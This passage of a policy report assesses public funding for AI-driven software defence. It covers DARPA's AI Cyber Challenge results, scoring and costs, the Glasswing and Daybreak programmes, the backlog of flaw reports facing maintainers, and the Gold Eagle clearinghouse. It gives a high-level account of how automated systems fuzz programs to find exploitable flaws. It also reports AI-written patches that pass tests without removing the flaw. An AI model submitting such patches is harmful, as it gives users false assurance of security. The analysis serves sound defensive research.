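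Whether a suitable product exists also affects e, because buyers who can't find one have to make exceptions. If a government required CHERI in its phones and servers today, its agencies would have to waive the rule, as the Air Force did for personal computers. A requirement to write new components in memory-safe languages would be much more practical. Suppliers already have the languages and tools, and an inspector can identify a program's language far more easily than judge a proof. Such a rule would do little for old code written in the C language, where the variable C is highest, unless automatic translation or repair makes that code much cheaper to fix.

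## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed that, by August 2025, AI systems could find and patch many flaws in large programs without human help. Seven competing systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them. But ordinary testing tools could have found about half of the planted flaws, and the advertised cost of $152 per success leaves out most of the cost of a repair. The results are also out of date, because the language models of 2025 were much weaker than today's.

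### The 2016 contest

DARPA had tried a similar idea before, in its Cyber Grand Challenge. In the August 2016 final, seven computers spent almost ten hours attacking each other's programs and patching their own without human help. According to Communications of the ACM, the challenge had a budget of $55 million, of which just under $4 million was prize money. The winning machine, Mayhem, then competed against human hackers at the DEF CON convention and came last of 15.

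The organisers had written the programs for the contest, so success did not show that the machines could handle a browser or a web server. But one machine found a version of a flaw in the email program Sendmail that researchers had long struggled to detect automatically. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, called the result "clear proof of principle" in DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). He expected it to help end attackers' natural advantage sooner.

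The 2016 contest left behind an archive of its programs and results, and a start-up, ForAllSecure, that hoped to use Mayhem to make debugging cheaper. It also gave people experience that the new contest could build on, though the value of this is hard to measure. The Shellphish team came third in 2016 and reached the final again in 2025, and Tyler Nighswander, who had been on the winning team in 2016, returned with the security company Theori.

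### Prizes and AI companies

DARPA launched the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023, and ARPA-H, the government's agency for health research, joined in March 2024. The prizes totalled $29.5 million. Seven small companies received $1 million each to develop their entries (DARPA, 2024), and the seven best teams in the August 2024 semifinal received $2 million each. The remaining $8.5 million went to the top three teams in the final.

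DARPA awarded $21 million, about 70% of the prize money, before the final began. A prize paid only for success excludes anyone who can't afford to work for two years without income. The early payments made this contest partly a research grant, although teams still had to compete for most of them. In return, finalists had to release their systems as open source before they could collect their prizes.

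Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their language models, or $50,000 per finalist, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also gave technical support, and Microsoft provided cloud computing for the semifinal. The credits were worth only about $1 million in total, but nearly every system relied on the companies' models. The companies also stood to gain, because the contest advertised their models to buyers of security tools.

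### How a cyber reasoning system works

Each challenge used the source code of a real open-source program, such as the network tool curl, usually with new flaws added. Competitors had to find flaws anywhere in the program in some challenges, while in others they were given a recent change and had to find the flaws it introduced. The organisers also supplied harnesses, small programs that feed data into one part of the software to test it automatically.

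A cyber reasoning system first selects which code to examine. In most of the finalists' systems, language models and conventional code scanners picked out suspicious functions. If a challenge involved a recent code change, the system could focus on the changed lines and the code that depends on them.

Next, it generates inputs that might make the program fail. The traditional method is fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of random variations of an input and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Fuzzing works badly when the input has a strict format. A random change to a spreadsheet file, for example, usually makes the file invalid, so the program rejects it before reaching the flaw. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a short script that produces a valid file. The two methods also work well together, because a fuzzer can start from the model's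 inputs that almost triggered the flaw, and the model can work on the parts of the code that the fuzzer hasn't reached.

The system then has to confirm that the input caused an error. A memory error often does no visible harm at first, so the system builds the program with a sanitizer, an added check that stops the program as soon as the error occurs. It runs the input again to see whether the crash repeats, and compares the crash with earlier ones, because thousands of inputs can trigger the same flaw.

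To write a patch, the system gives a language model the crash report and the relevant code, and the model looks for the cause and proposes a change. The system then rebuilds the program, reruns the crashing input and usually runs the project's tests. If anything fails, the system sends the error back to the model for another attempt.

The teams combined these parts very differently. Team Atlanta, the winner, used eight patching agents and accepted the first valid patch any of them produced. The academic team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing to find flaws. Another academic team, called All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, had AI write over 90% of its system.

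### How scoring favoured repairs

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set these values:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that reliably crashes the program | 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw | 6 |
| Correct verdict on whether a bug report is true | 1 |
| Correct link between a crash and its patch | Half of their combined points |

The value of a crash, patch or verdict fell steadily to half by the deadline, 6 or 12 hours after the challenge began. A team that immediately found a flaw, patched it and linked the two earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, compared with 2 for only finding it. If the patch failed, it earned nothing and the team lost a point for the incorrect link, leaving it with 1 point before any penalty for accuracy.

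That penalty multiplied a team's score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its counted submissions that were correct. With 90% correct, a team lost almost nothing. With 50% correct it lost about 6%, and with 40% about 13%. This is lenient compared with real life, where the volunteers who maintain an open-source program would probably stop reading submissions if half of them were wrong. DARPA wanted to leave room for experiments, and even this mild penalty decided one of the prizes. Theori would have come second without it, but finished third and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

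A patch had to pass the program's functional tests and stop every crashing input for the flaw it targeted, including inputs found by rival teams and the organisers. This rule was clever because it used each team's discoveries to test the other teams' patches.

Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, said in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that many people were already working on finding flaws automatically and that the gap was in patching them. The rules rewarded patching heavily, but most teams' systems could not write a patch until they had a crash to work from. The contest therefore also paid for better tools for finding flaws, which attackers can use too.

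### Reading the results

The final round ran for about 143 hours. Its 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, mostly imitated past flaws, but the organisers wrote new versions so that no language model could have memorised the answers. DARPA has published two sets of success rates for the same results:

| Number of planted flaws | Found (54) | Patched (43) |
|---|---|---|
| 70, as first announced | 77% | 61% |
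| 63, after a correction | 86% | 68% |

The rates on the second line are correct. The systems patched 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the flaws they found. DARPA also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, which is incorrect.

These totals combine the results of seven systems, and a user of any one system would have done worse. The runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits (2025), reports finding 28 flaws and patching 19.

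In the semifinal a year earlier, nearly 40 systems together had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The improvement is impressive, but some of it may have come from changes to the contest. The semifinal used different programs, set much tighter limits on computing, and accepted a team's patch only if that team had also found the flaw.

The average time to submit a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. That average covers only flaws that a system patched, and it excludes the time maintainers would need to review the patch and users would need to install it.

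The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 25, ten in C and 15 in Java, with patches for 12. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its count is probably more complete, because Zhang and colleagues had the full contest database, whereas DARPA was still reporting the flaws to maintainers when it announced its figure.

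Neither number is a good measure of how dangerous the flaws were. DARPA counted any crash that a harness could trigger as a vulnerability, and lkmidas (2025), a contestant, notes that this included cases where a program ran out of time or memory. Only two of the 25 real flaws are listed as buffer overflows. Most of the Java flaws made a program run out of memory or stack space, which can knock a server offline but doesn't normally let an attacker take control of it.

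### What ordinary fuzzing could find

To test how much of the contest needed AI, Zhang and colleagues also ran a standard fuzzer on the contest programs for up to six hours at a time. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to have stricter formats.

This result doesn't mean that a fuzzer would have matched the finalists. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses that they knew could reach a flaw, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs succeeded. A contest system had to search up to 55 harnesses per program without knowing which ones could reach a flaw. However, the organisers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find so that they could test patching, and the 86% discovery rate would be much less impressive if readers knew how many of the flaws were easy.

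The better evidence for AI is the 22 flaws that the contest systems found and the fuzzer did not. Fourteen were in Java. Triggering one required a valid spreadsheet file with particular contents, and others required text patterns or compressed data that random changes almost never get right. In 15 of the 22 cases the system knew which recent change to examine, so the results show more about checking new code than about searching old code. Checking new code is still useful, since programmers change important software every day.

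Language models probably account for most of these 22 discoveries. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain describes a system that found several of them using only language models and basic fuzzing. Kathleen Fisher, the first manager of HACMS, headed the DARPA office responsible for the contest. She recalled that the competitors had initially expected traditional analysis tools to win.

The fuzzer and all the finalists missed the same seven planted flaws. Two of these involved encryption or similar calculations, in which the language models kept making mistakes that an ordinary calculation tool could have caught.

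### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, scored almost 80% more than the runner-up. Its main advantage was that its system kept working. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working after the third and fourth phases. A fuzzer could find many of the later flaws, so Team Atlanta collected points that its closest rivals could have won too.

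Smaller faults hurt other entries. 42-b3yond-6ug did very well at finding flaws, but a bug in its patch-submission code left it with hardly any points for repairs. The system from Lacrosse, another finalist, produced over 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw and then ran out of resources. Even Team Atlanta found a serious bug in its system six hours before the deadline, and the system failed on all the challenges based on one Java library.

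Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that did no more than apply basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The group includes competition organisers and members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, among them its leader, Taesoo Kim. This gave them unusually good access to the data, but also some reason to present Team Atlanta's engineering as decisive. The records of when each system stopped do support their conclusion.

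If reliability decided the ranking, the contest was a poor test of which method works best. This matters because funders normally offer prizes when they don't know which method to back. The Java results are more informative because the organisers released nearly all the Java flaws early, while most systems were still running. Theori scored highest for finding these flaws and Team Atlanta for patching them.

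It was still fair to reward reliability, because a tool that stops halfway through the week is of limited use to a hospital, however good its methods are. DARPA had held three unscored practice rounds to expose such failures, and the final would probably have gone worse without them.

### Patches that pass every test but are wrong

A patch is harder to check than a crash. A program either crashes or it doesn't, but a patch can stop the crash without removing the cause, or break something that no test covers. In the twelve-byte copy, for instance, a patch might cut every name to eight letters. This would prevent the overflow, but "Alexandra" and "Alexandria" would become the same user.

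To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the crashing input and error report for each planted flaw. One was Claude Code, a general programming agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent that was also part of Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Two people then reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check:

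| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the checks | Flaws with a patch that was really correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 | 38% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 | 46% |

Claude Code could repair 52% of the flaws, but judging by automatic checks alone, the figure would have been 84%. A common mistake was to stop an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds, which leaves the faulty logic in place. A patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another, to a library that unpacks archives, altered the links between files when it should only have checked them for safety. As in Hassnain's tests of AI translations, the automatic checks missed errors because nobody had written tests for the affected behaviour.

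The contest systems were probably better than these two agents. They correctly repaired 16 flaws that neither agent could, and their patches had to withstand the crashing inputs of seven teams. But the contest's accuracy figures don't directly measure how often its patches were wrong:

| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Accurate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
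| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |

Team Atlanta submitted by far the largest number of accurate patches, and a high percentage of its patches were accurate. Shellphish had a higher percentage, partly because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, but it repaired only about a third as many flaws. Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had lower percentages, at least partly because the rules counted duplicate patches as inaccurate and both teams submitted bursts of patches on one or two challenges. The rules also excluded patches that failed the functional tests from the accuracy calculation, which inflated some of the percentages.

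More importantly, a patch may have counted as accurate even if it contained a mistake that no test could detect. Some of the 43 patched flaws may therefore have received no correct patch, although the rate was probably well below the 38 to 46% of the two simpler agents. Team Atlanta acknowledges this problem and describes a patch that passes the tests as only "likely correct". One of its examples is a Java patch that catches every possible error, which stops the crash but leaves the flaw in place.

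Newer models surely make fewer of these mistakes. But a higher pass rate on automated tests would not prove that, because these patches had passed such tests too.

### What $152 leaves out

DARPA says the teams spent about $152 per task. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* defines this as the cost of one success, which could be a crash, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a link between findings. The average therefore includes both patches and much easier tasks.

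It also seems to include many duplicates. The teams spent $359,000 in the final on cloud computing and language models, and dividing this by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 correct submissions once repeated crashes are removed. The cost depends heavily on what one counts:

| What counts as a success | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's "task success" | About 2,360 | $152 |
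| Correct submission, without duplicates | About 430 | About $830 |
| Accurate patch by any team | 99 | About $3,600 |
| Planted flaw that at least one team patched | 43 | About $8,300 |

The last figure is too pessimistic for a company running only one system, because seven teams were paying to search the same code. Theori spent about $1,600 per accurate patch, Trail of Bits about $2,100 and Team Atlanta about $3,300. These prices are reasonable for repairing a serious flaw, but they are more than ten times the advertised price.

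DARPA compares the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The comparison is unfair because a bounty usually pays for a new flaw in a real product and has to cover the finder's labour, while the $152 covers only machine time and may have paid for another copy of a known crash.

The figure also leaves out nearly all human work. The organisers supplied a harness for every scored challenge and, as Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) explains, often functional tests too. An ordinary project may have neither, so somebody would have to write them, and somebody also has to review the patches. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the two agents used $341 worth of AI, but checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks, which at any normal programmer's salary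 cost far more.

The $152 also excludes the cost of building the systems. Prizes totalled $29.5 million, or about $4.2 million for each of the seven finalists' systems. That total was about 82 times what the teams spent on running their systems in the final. DARPA probably spent much more in total, because it also had to design the challenges and run the contest. In the 2016 contest, prizes made up less than a tenth of the budget.

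The prize money was meant to buy systems that others could use for years at little extra cost. Dividing it by the 43 patches would not give a meaningful price per patch, since the planted flaws were only a test. The return depends on whether anyone uses the systems, and *OSS-CRS*, by Chin, Kim and colleagues, reports that all seven remained largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists.

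## Did the AI Cyber Challenge change how software is repaired?

The AI Cyber Challenge has done little so far to change how people repair software. Its systems are free to use, but there is hardly any evidence that the volunteers who maintain open-source programs run them. AI companies have since found far more flaws with newer models, mostly at their own expense, and maintainers have repaired only a small fraction of those flaws. DARPA was right to treat repair as the neglected problem, but the backlog of unrepaired flaws has grown since the contest ended.

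### What happened to the seven systems

Four of the seven systems were available when DARPA announced the winners in August 2025, and the other three were due within weeks. DARPA and ARPA-H gave out another $1.4 million to help put the technology to use, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. That was less than a twentieth of the $29.5 million in prizes, which seems very little given how often the earlier programmes stalled between a working prototype and ordinary use.

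Chin and colleagues, who include Team Atlanta's leader, studied the released code about half a year later. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needs more than 20 rented machines and about 46 terabytes of storage in Microsoft's cloud. It also sends commands to that cloud while it runs, so nobody could run it on a new program once DARPA's contest environment had closed.

Some of the other systems are easier to run. Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain released standalone versions after the contest, and Shellphish published instructions for running its system locally. Chin and colleagues call all seven systems "largely unusable" outside their original teams, which is a little harsh given these releases. But they also found that each team had built its system as a single unit, so a user who wants one team's fuzzer and another team's patch writer has to rebuild one of them inside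 the other team's system.

Computing cost is another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that the finalists could spend hundreds of dollars on each challenge, while a small project needs something that runs cheaply on one machine. Without a spending limit, a single run can cost over $1,000 an hour. A project would also have to pay for access to a language model and fit the results into its normal bug-handling process. Somebody would still have to check the patches, since many that pass the automatic tests are wrong.

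### An attempt to rescue the winner

Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, free software for running these systems on one machine with a fixed budget. It works with the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service, which covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. They moved the three bug-finding parts of Atlantis into OSS-CRS and ran them on eight projects, for at most 24 hours and $50 of AI use each.

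The system found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. The AI use cost at most $40 per bug, excluding the cost of the computer and of the people who reviewed every patch before sending it. Chin and colleagues reported in March 2026 that maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one and not yet replied about the other six.

Moving the three parts took about eight person-days. That figure excludes the work of building OSS-CRS, and some of the people involved already knew Atlantis well. Still, it suggests that DARPA could have avoided much of the problem with little effort by requiring every finalist to show, before collecting its prize, that its system could run on an ordinary machine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a track with tight limits on computing.

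OSS-CRS has carried over less of the AI Cyber Challenge's repair work than of its bug-finding work. The contest gave three times as many points for a patch as for a crash, but the only dedicated repair system in the first version of OSS-CRS is a new one that uses Claude Code. OSS-CRS also requires a test harness, which many small projects don't have.

Apart from these three fixes and the repairs to real flaws found during the contest, there is little public evidence that maintainers have benefited. Nobody appears to have published a count of projects that regularly run any of the seven systems.

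### Where the teams went

The contest did give DARPA a supplier in Theori, which came third and sells a tool called Xint that searches software for flaws. Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026), a company press release, describes two later jobs for the agency. Theori's team first joined a DARPA bounty programme to find and repair flaws in important open-source projects. In September 2026 DARPA chose Theori to examine messaging apps that the American military uses. In its application for that work, the company reported three flaws, found in a one-hour scan, that could crash the Android version of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Signal's developers fixed them.

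This is real use, but mainly for finding flaws. Xint's customers receive a demonstration of each flaw and suggestions for repairing it, and their own engineers make the repairs. Theori's skill also can't be credited much to the contest, because the company was founded in 2016 and had already won many hacking competitions.

Some of the experience gained in the challenge has moved to larger companies. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, lists both Microsoft and Georgia Tech as affiliations in the two 2026 papers discussed above. Few people have built a complete system for finding and repairing flaws, so this movement of experience may matter more than the released code, though its effect is very hard to measure.

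### What the AI companies built

Google provides the clearest sign that the contest influenced a company. Its Project Zero team wrote in November 2024 that it was inspired to try Google's agent, Big Sleep, on the SQLite database after Team Atlanta found a bug there during the contest's semifinal. Big Sleep found a more serious memory error, which SQLite's developers fixed before it reached an official release.

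In October 2025 Google introduced CodeMender, an agent that writes repairs. The company reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed every patch before submission. But Chin and colleagues recount that the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without patches and called the reports "CVE slop".

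Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The project gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws, so that they could search their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. In October 2026 it merged Glasswing with another scheme into three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

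OpenAI's Daybreak focuses more on repair. In its Patch the Planet programme, the company works with security researchers who look for flaws, write fixes and help maintainers install them. OpenAI counts 661 patches developed and tested, of which maintainers have accepted 458, or 69% (Otto (2026), in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*). Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have their own project, MDASH, and the GitHub Blog described a pilot of it in November 2026.

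### Did the contest speed any of this up?

The SQLite story shows that the contest gave Google an idea for a test. It doesn't show that Google would have been much slower without the contest, because Google was already developing the agent. The companies that donated credits probably also learned something from watching seven teams use their models. But they were improving those models for many other reasons, and a model that is better at programming in general is usually better at finding flaws too.

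DARPA may have a better claim to having set repair as the goal. Kathleen Fisher told reporters at the final that the contest had "fundamentally changed our understanding" of what machines could fix. Like the contest, OpenAI's Daybreak delivers a tested patch with each flaw. However, nobody at OpenAI appears to have named the contest as the reason, and maintainers were already asking for patches.

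The contest's results were overtaken. Two months after Chin and colleagues reported ten new bugs, Anthropic's count of flaws reported to maintainers had passed 1,500. Anthropic had searched far more programs and presumably spent far more, so this doesn't prove that Mythos is better value for money. The contest's methods may still be useful, because OSS-CRS users can switch to a newer model by editing a settings file. But a funder could reasonably conclude that public money bought an early demonstration of something the AI companies would have built within a year or so.

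### From bad reports to too many good ones

Maintainers first complained about AI because people used it to write bad bug reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the network tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving so many worthless AI-written reports. A bounty makes this problem worse because a sender risks almost nothing by submitting a false report and might earn a reward.

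In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says the complaint changed in the spring of 2026, when Mythos appeared. Since then many more of the reports have described real flaws, and Robinson says even Stenberg has come to recognise the value of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

Real flaws still take time to handle. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August 2026 it was receiving roughly 70. If each took three hours to understand and answer, an invented but modest figure, the monthly work would rise from 27 hours to 210. That is more than one person's full-time job, and it doesn't include time spent on repairs.

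Many of the reports also repeat each other. Poireault recounts that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the private list for reporting security flaws in the kernel "almost entirely unmanageable". Several researchers would run the same AI tool on the kernel and report the same flaw. Each of them may have done useful work, but the maintainers had to read all the reports to find the duplicates.

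Michael Aiello, an OpenAI executive, told an audience in October that some maintainers had stopped accepting AI-written reports. Aiello thinks most of the reported flaws are probably real, but that many aren't serious enough to deserve a maintainer's time. Ignoring all the reports is understandable, but a report of a dangerous flaw could then go unread among hundreds about harmless ones.

### Anthropic's 217 repairs

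Anthropic publishes a running record of the flaws its models find in open-source software, so outsiders can measure the backlog. Anthropic's dashboard and a review by VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a security firm, give these figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models have found | 37,966 |
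| Findings that outside security firms have reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings the firms judged valid | 6,009 |
| Findings on the dashboard's main count of reports to maintainers | 1,862 |
| Findings Anthropic reported directly, which may include false alarms | 3,225 |
| Findings marked as fixed | 217 |

According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), 217 flaws were marked fixed, compared with another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

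The gap is also widening. On 22 May the same dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones, as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Between then and November, maintainers fixed about 22 a month. At that rate they would need about 18 years to deal with the 4,866, even if Anthropic reported no more. Repairs have also slowed. VulnCheck counted only 15 more between early September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its ledger.

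Anthropic has reasonable answers to some of this. Dividing the 217 repairs by all 37,966 findings would be unfair, because nobody outside the company has reviewed most of the findings and maintainers haven't received them. The company can also count only the repairs it knows about. VulnCheck itself found 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that credit Anthropic, about twice the ledger's count of repairs. Developers usually publish an entry when a patch is ready, so the true number of repairs is probably well above 217.

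Cornelißen adds that the ledger leaves out whatever Glasswing's partners find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are Anthropic's own examples, but they are plausible because Oracle can order its engineers to work on security, which nobody can do with volunteers.

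VulnCheck's criticism of quality is harder to answer. Anthropic's 94.2% validity rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, though some of the 19 may have described real bugs. The ledger also contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that three totals fell in November because the company stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn reports. Publishing the correction was honest, but maintainers had already received many of the duplicates by then.

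Anthropic said human review was the step that limited how fast it could report flaws. Reporting some findings without that review removes the limit for Anthropic but leaves the checking to maintainers, who have less money and fewer people. Skipping review may still be justified for a flaw that attackers are likely to find soon. For most flaws, a company that can afford to scan 1,000 projects can probably also afford to check its findings before reporting them.

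### Why AI can't simply write the patches

The obvious solution is for the models to repair the flaws they find. Researchers at 1Password, which makes password software, tested this by asking two strong models of mid-2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complex flaws. They varied the instructions and the way the models worked, sometimes adding a tool that checked each attempt. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change anything else.

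*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports that both models it tested had a low success rate at patching six difficult flaws. Their patches often closed some routes to a flaw but missed others, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The contest's patches had the same faults a year earlier. The sample was small and deliberately hard, and stronger models have appeared since, so the result doesn't show how often AI fails on ordinary flaws. It is still a good reason to review such patches before installing them.

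Daybreak's results are more encouraging. Maintainers accepted 458 of its patches, which is more than two thirds of the total and over twice the 217 repairs in Anthropic's ledger. The two programmes may count different kinds of flaw, and an accepted patch isn't necessarily correct. But the difference fits what maintainers have asked for, since a tested patch and an expert to answer questions leave them with far less work than a description of the problem alone.

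Even a perfect patch has to reach the computers that run the program. When one of OpenAI's partners found a flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, OpenAI and the PHP Foundation had to confirm it, develop a fix and coordinate its release with many other organisations. Aiello admitted that this didn't go perfectly. *Open-source security rests on understanding risks, scaling fixes* (Geller, 2026) covers a report by IBM, which runs its own clearinghouse for open-source flaws. According to the report, a security team must also understand the risk, decide whether to act, find a fix that works for its version and get it to the software that needs it.

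Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. AI makes that comparison faster, so customers who install patches slowly may be in more danger after a patch is published than before. The AI Cyber Challenge stopped timing teams when they submitted a patch. It therefore did not measure the wait for a maintainer to accept the patch or the delay after the maintainer publishes it, which together account for most of the delay in 2026.

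### Gold Eagle

The American government responded with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which collects reports of flaws and tries to get the most urgent ones repaired. President Trump ordered its creation in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced its launch on 14 July. The Treasury leads it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. The Treasury was an odd choice for a software programme, though large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

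Companies join the clearinghouse voluntarily, because an executive order can direct agencies but can't compel companies. The White House's announcement (2026) refers only to the government's existing powers and resources. A senior official told reporters that the clearinghouse relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some legal protection when they share information about threats. That law was due to expire in September 2026, and the official said that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" if it wasn't renewed (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

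Gold Eagle's software receives a report of a flaw, checks whether the flaw is real and looks for duplicates. If the report qualifies, the software opens a case in VINCE, an existing system in which researchers and software makers discuss a flaw privately before publishing it (Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE and staffs it with a team of analysts. Engineers from government and industry are then supposed to decide which flaws matter most and help to fix them.

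This could deal with duplicates like those that annoyed Torvalds, but only if people send their reports to Gold Eagle first. Most researchers will keep going directly to the maintainers. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on reporting flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the university's team doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could then wait weeks or months at Gold Eagle, which would move the maintainers' backlog there without reducing it.

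Moussouris also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a very attractive target. An attacker who broke into it could learn about flaws in hundreds of programs at once. The Record reported at the launch that officials were still creating a way to pass on the flaws without leaking them.

Other critics think the programme is unnecessary. Alex Stamos, a security officer at a company that sells AI security tools, said private firms were doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead of giving its work to the Treasury. Stamos's employer benefits if the work stays private, but the argument for rebuilding CISA doesn't depend on that interest. Researchers and software makers have worked with CISA and the university's team for years, and trust matters a great deal when people hand over details of unrepaired flaws.

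Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, thinks the government would be more useful telling organisations about a flaw and what to do next. That seems right, because officials know which foreign hackers are attacking which industries. A water company with 500 patches to install needs to know which five are urgent, and neither a volunteer maintainer nor an AI company that sees only the code can tell it.

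The government does not appear to have published any results from Gold Eagle. Its launch statement doesn't include the number of flaws received or repaired. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the statement also doesn't specify whether software makers have promised to write patches, or infrastructure operators to install them. In August Moussouris advised officials to record a baseline so they could later tell whether the programme had helped. Officials could start simply by comparing the time from report to installed patch for flaws inside and outside the programme, allowing for the greater urgency of those inside.

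### The industry's own coalitions

Companies and foundations announced at least five coalitions to help open-source maintainers in about the same period:

| Coalition | Organiser | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat, its open-source software company | May |
| Athena | Chainguard | June |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | June |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | Fintech Open Source Foundation, a forum for the financial industry | June |
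| Open Secure AI Alliance | The chip maker NVIDIA | July |

They differ in whom they serve. Lightwell focuses on the versions of open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers already run. This fills a gap, because volunteers usually repair only the newest version of a program, while a bank may have to keep using an old one for years. Chainguard's head of security said banks had approached the company after AI models found flaws that the banks were "not equipped to fix". These customers have money and a pressing need, so the market will probably supply repairs for the software they use.

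A small library that no large customer has noticed is in a much weaker position. It may be used in thousands of products, and the one volunteer who maintains it can now receive more reports in a month than in the previous five years. IBM has little commercial reason to help until a customer asks. Public money for repair would do the most good there, by paying engineers to check reports and to write and test patches.

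## How far do these precedents fit the funding of defensive AI?

The earlier programmes are a good guide to funding proofs and safe rewrites of software that nobody else will pay to secure. They are a weaker guide where AI companies already spend heavily, and they offer little help with making AI models themselves safe. People who want to fund defensive AI mostly cite these programmes to show that a technology works, and give less attention to how few users it reached.

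### A hundred million lines of Rust

The most ambitious plan is the Great Refactor, which would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code, mostly C and C++, into Rust before 2030. Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed it for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, in *The Great Refactor* (2025). They want a new non-profit to do the work for about $100 million over five years. The American government would provide $50 to $75 million, and technology companies much of the rest.

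The non-profit would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers. One of Bradley and Sastry's examples is dnsmasq, a small networking program found in most versions of Linux and many home routers. It had one main maintainer in 2017, when memory errors came to light that let attackers run their own code on those devices.

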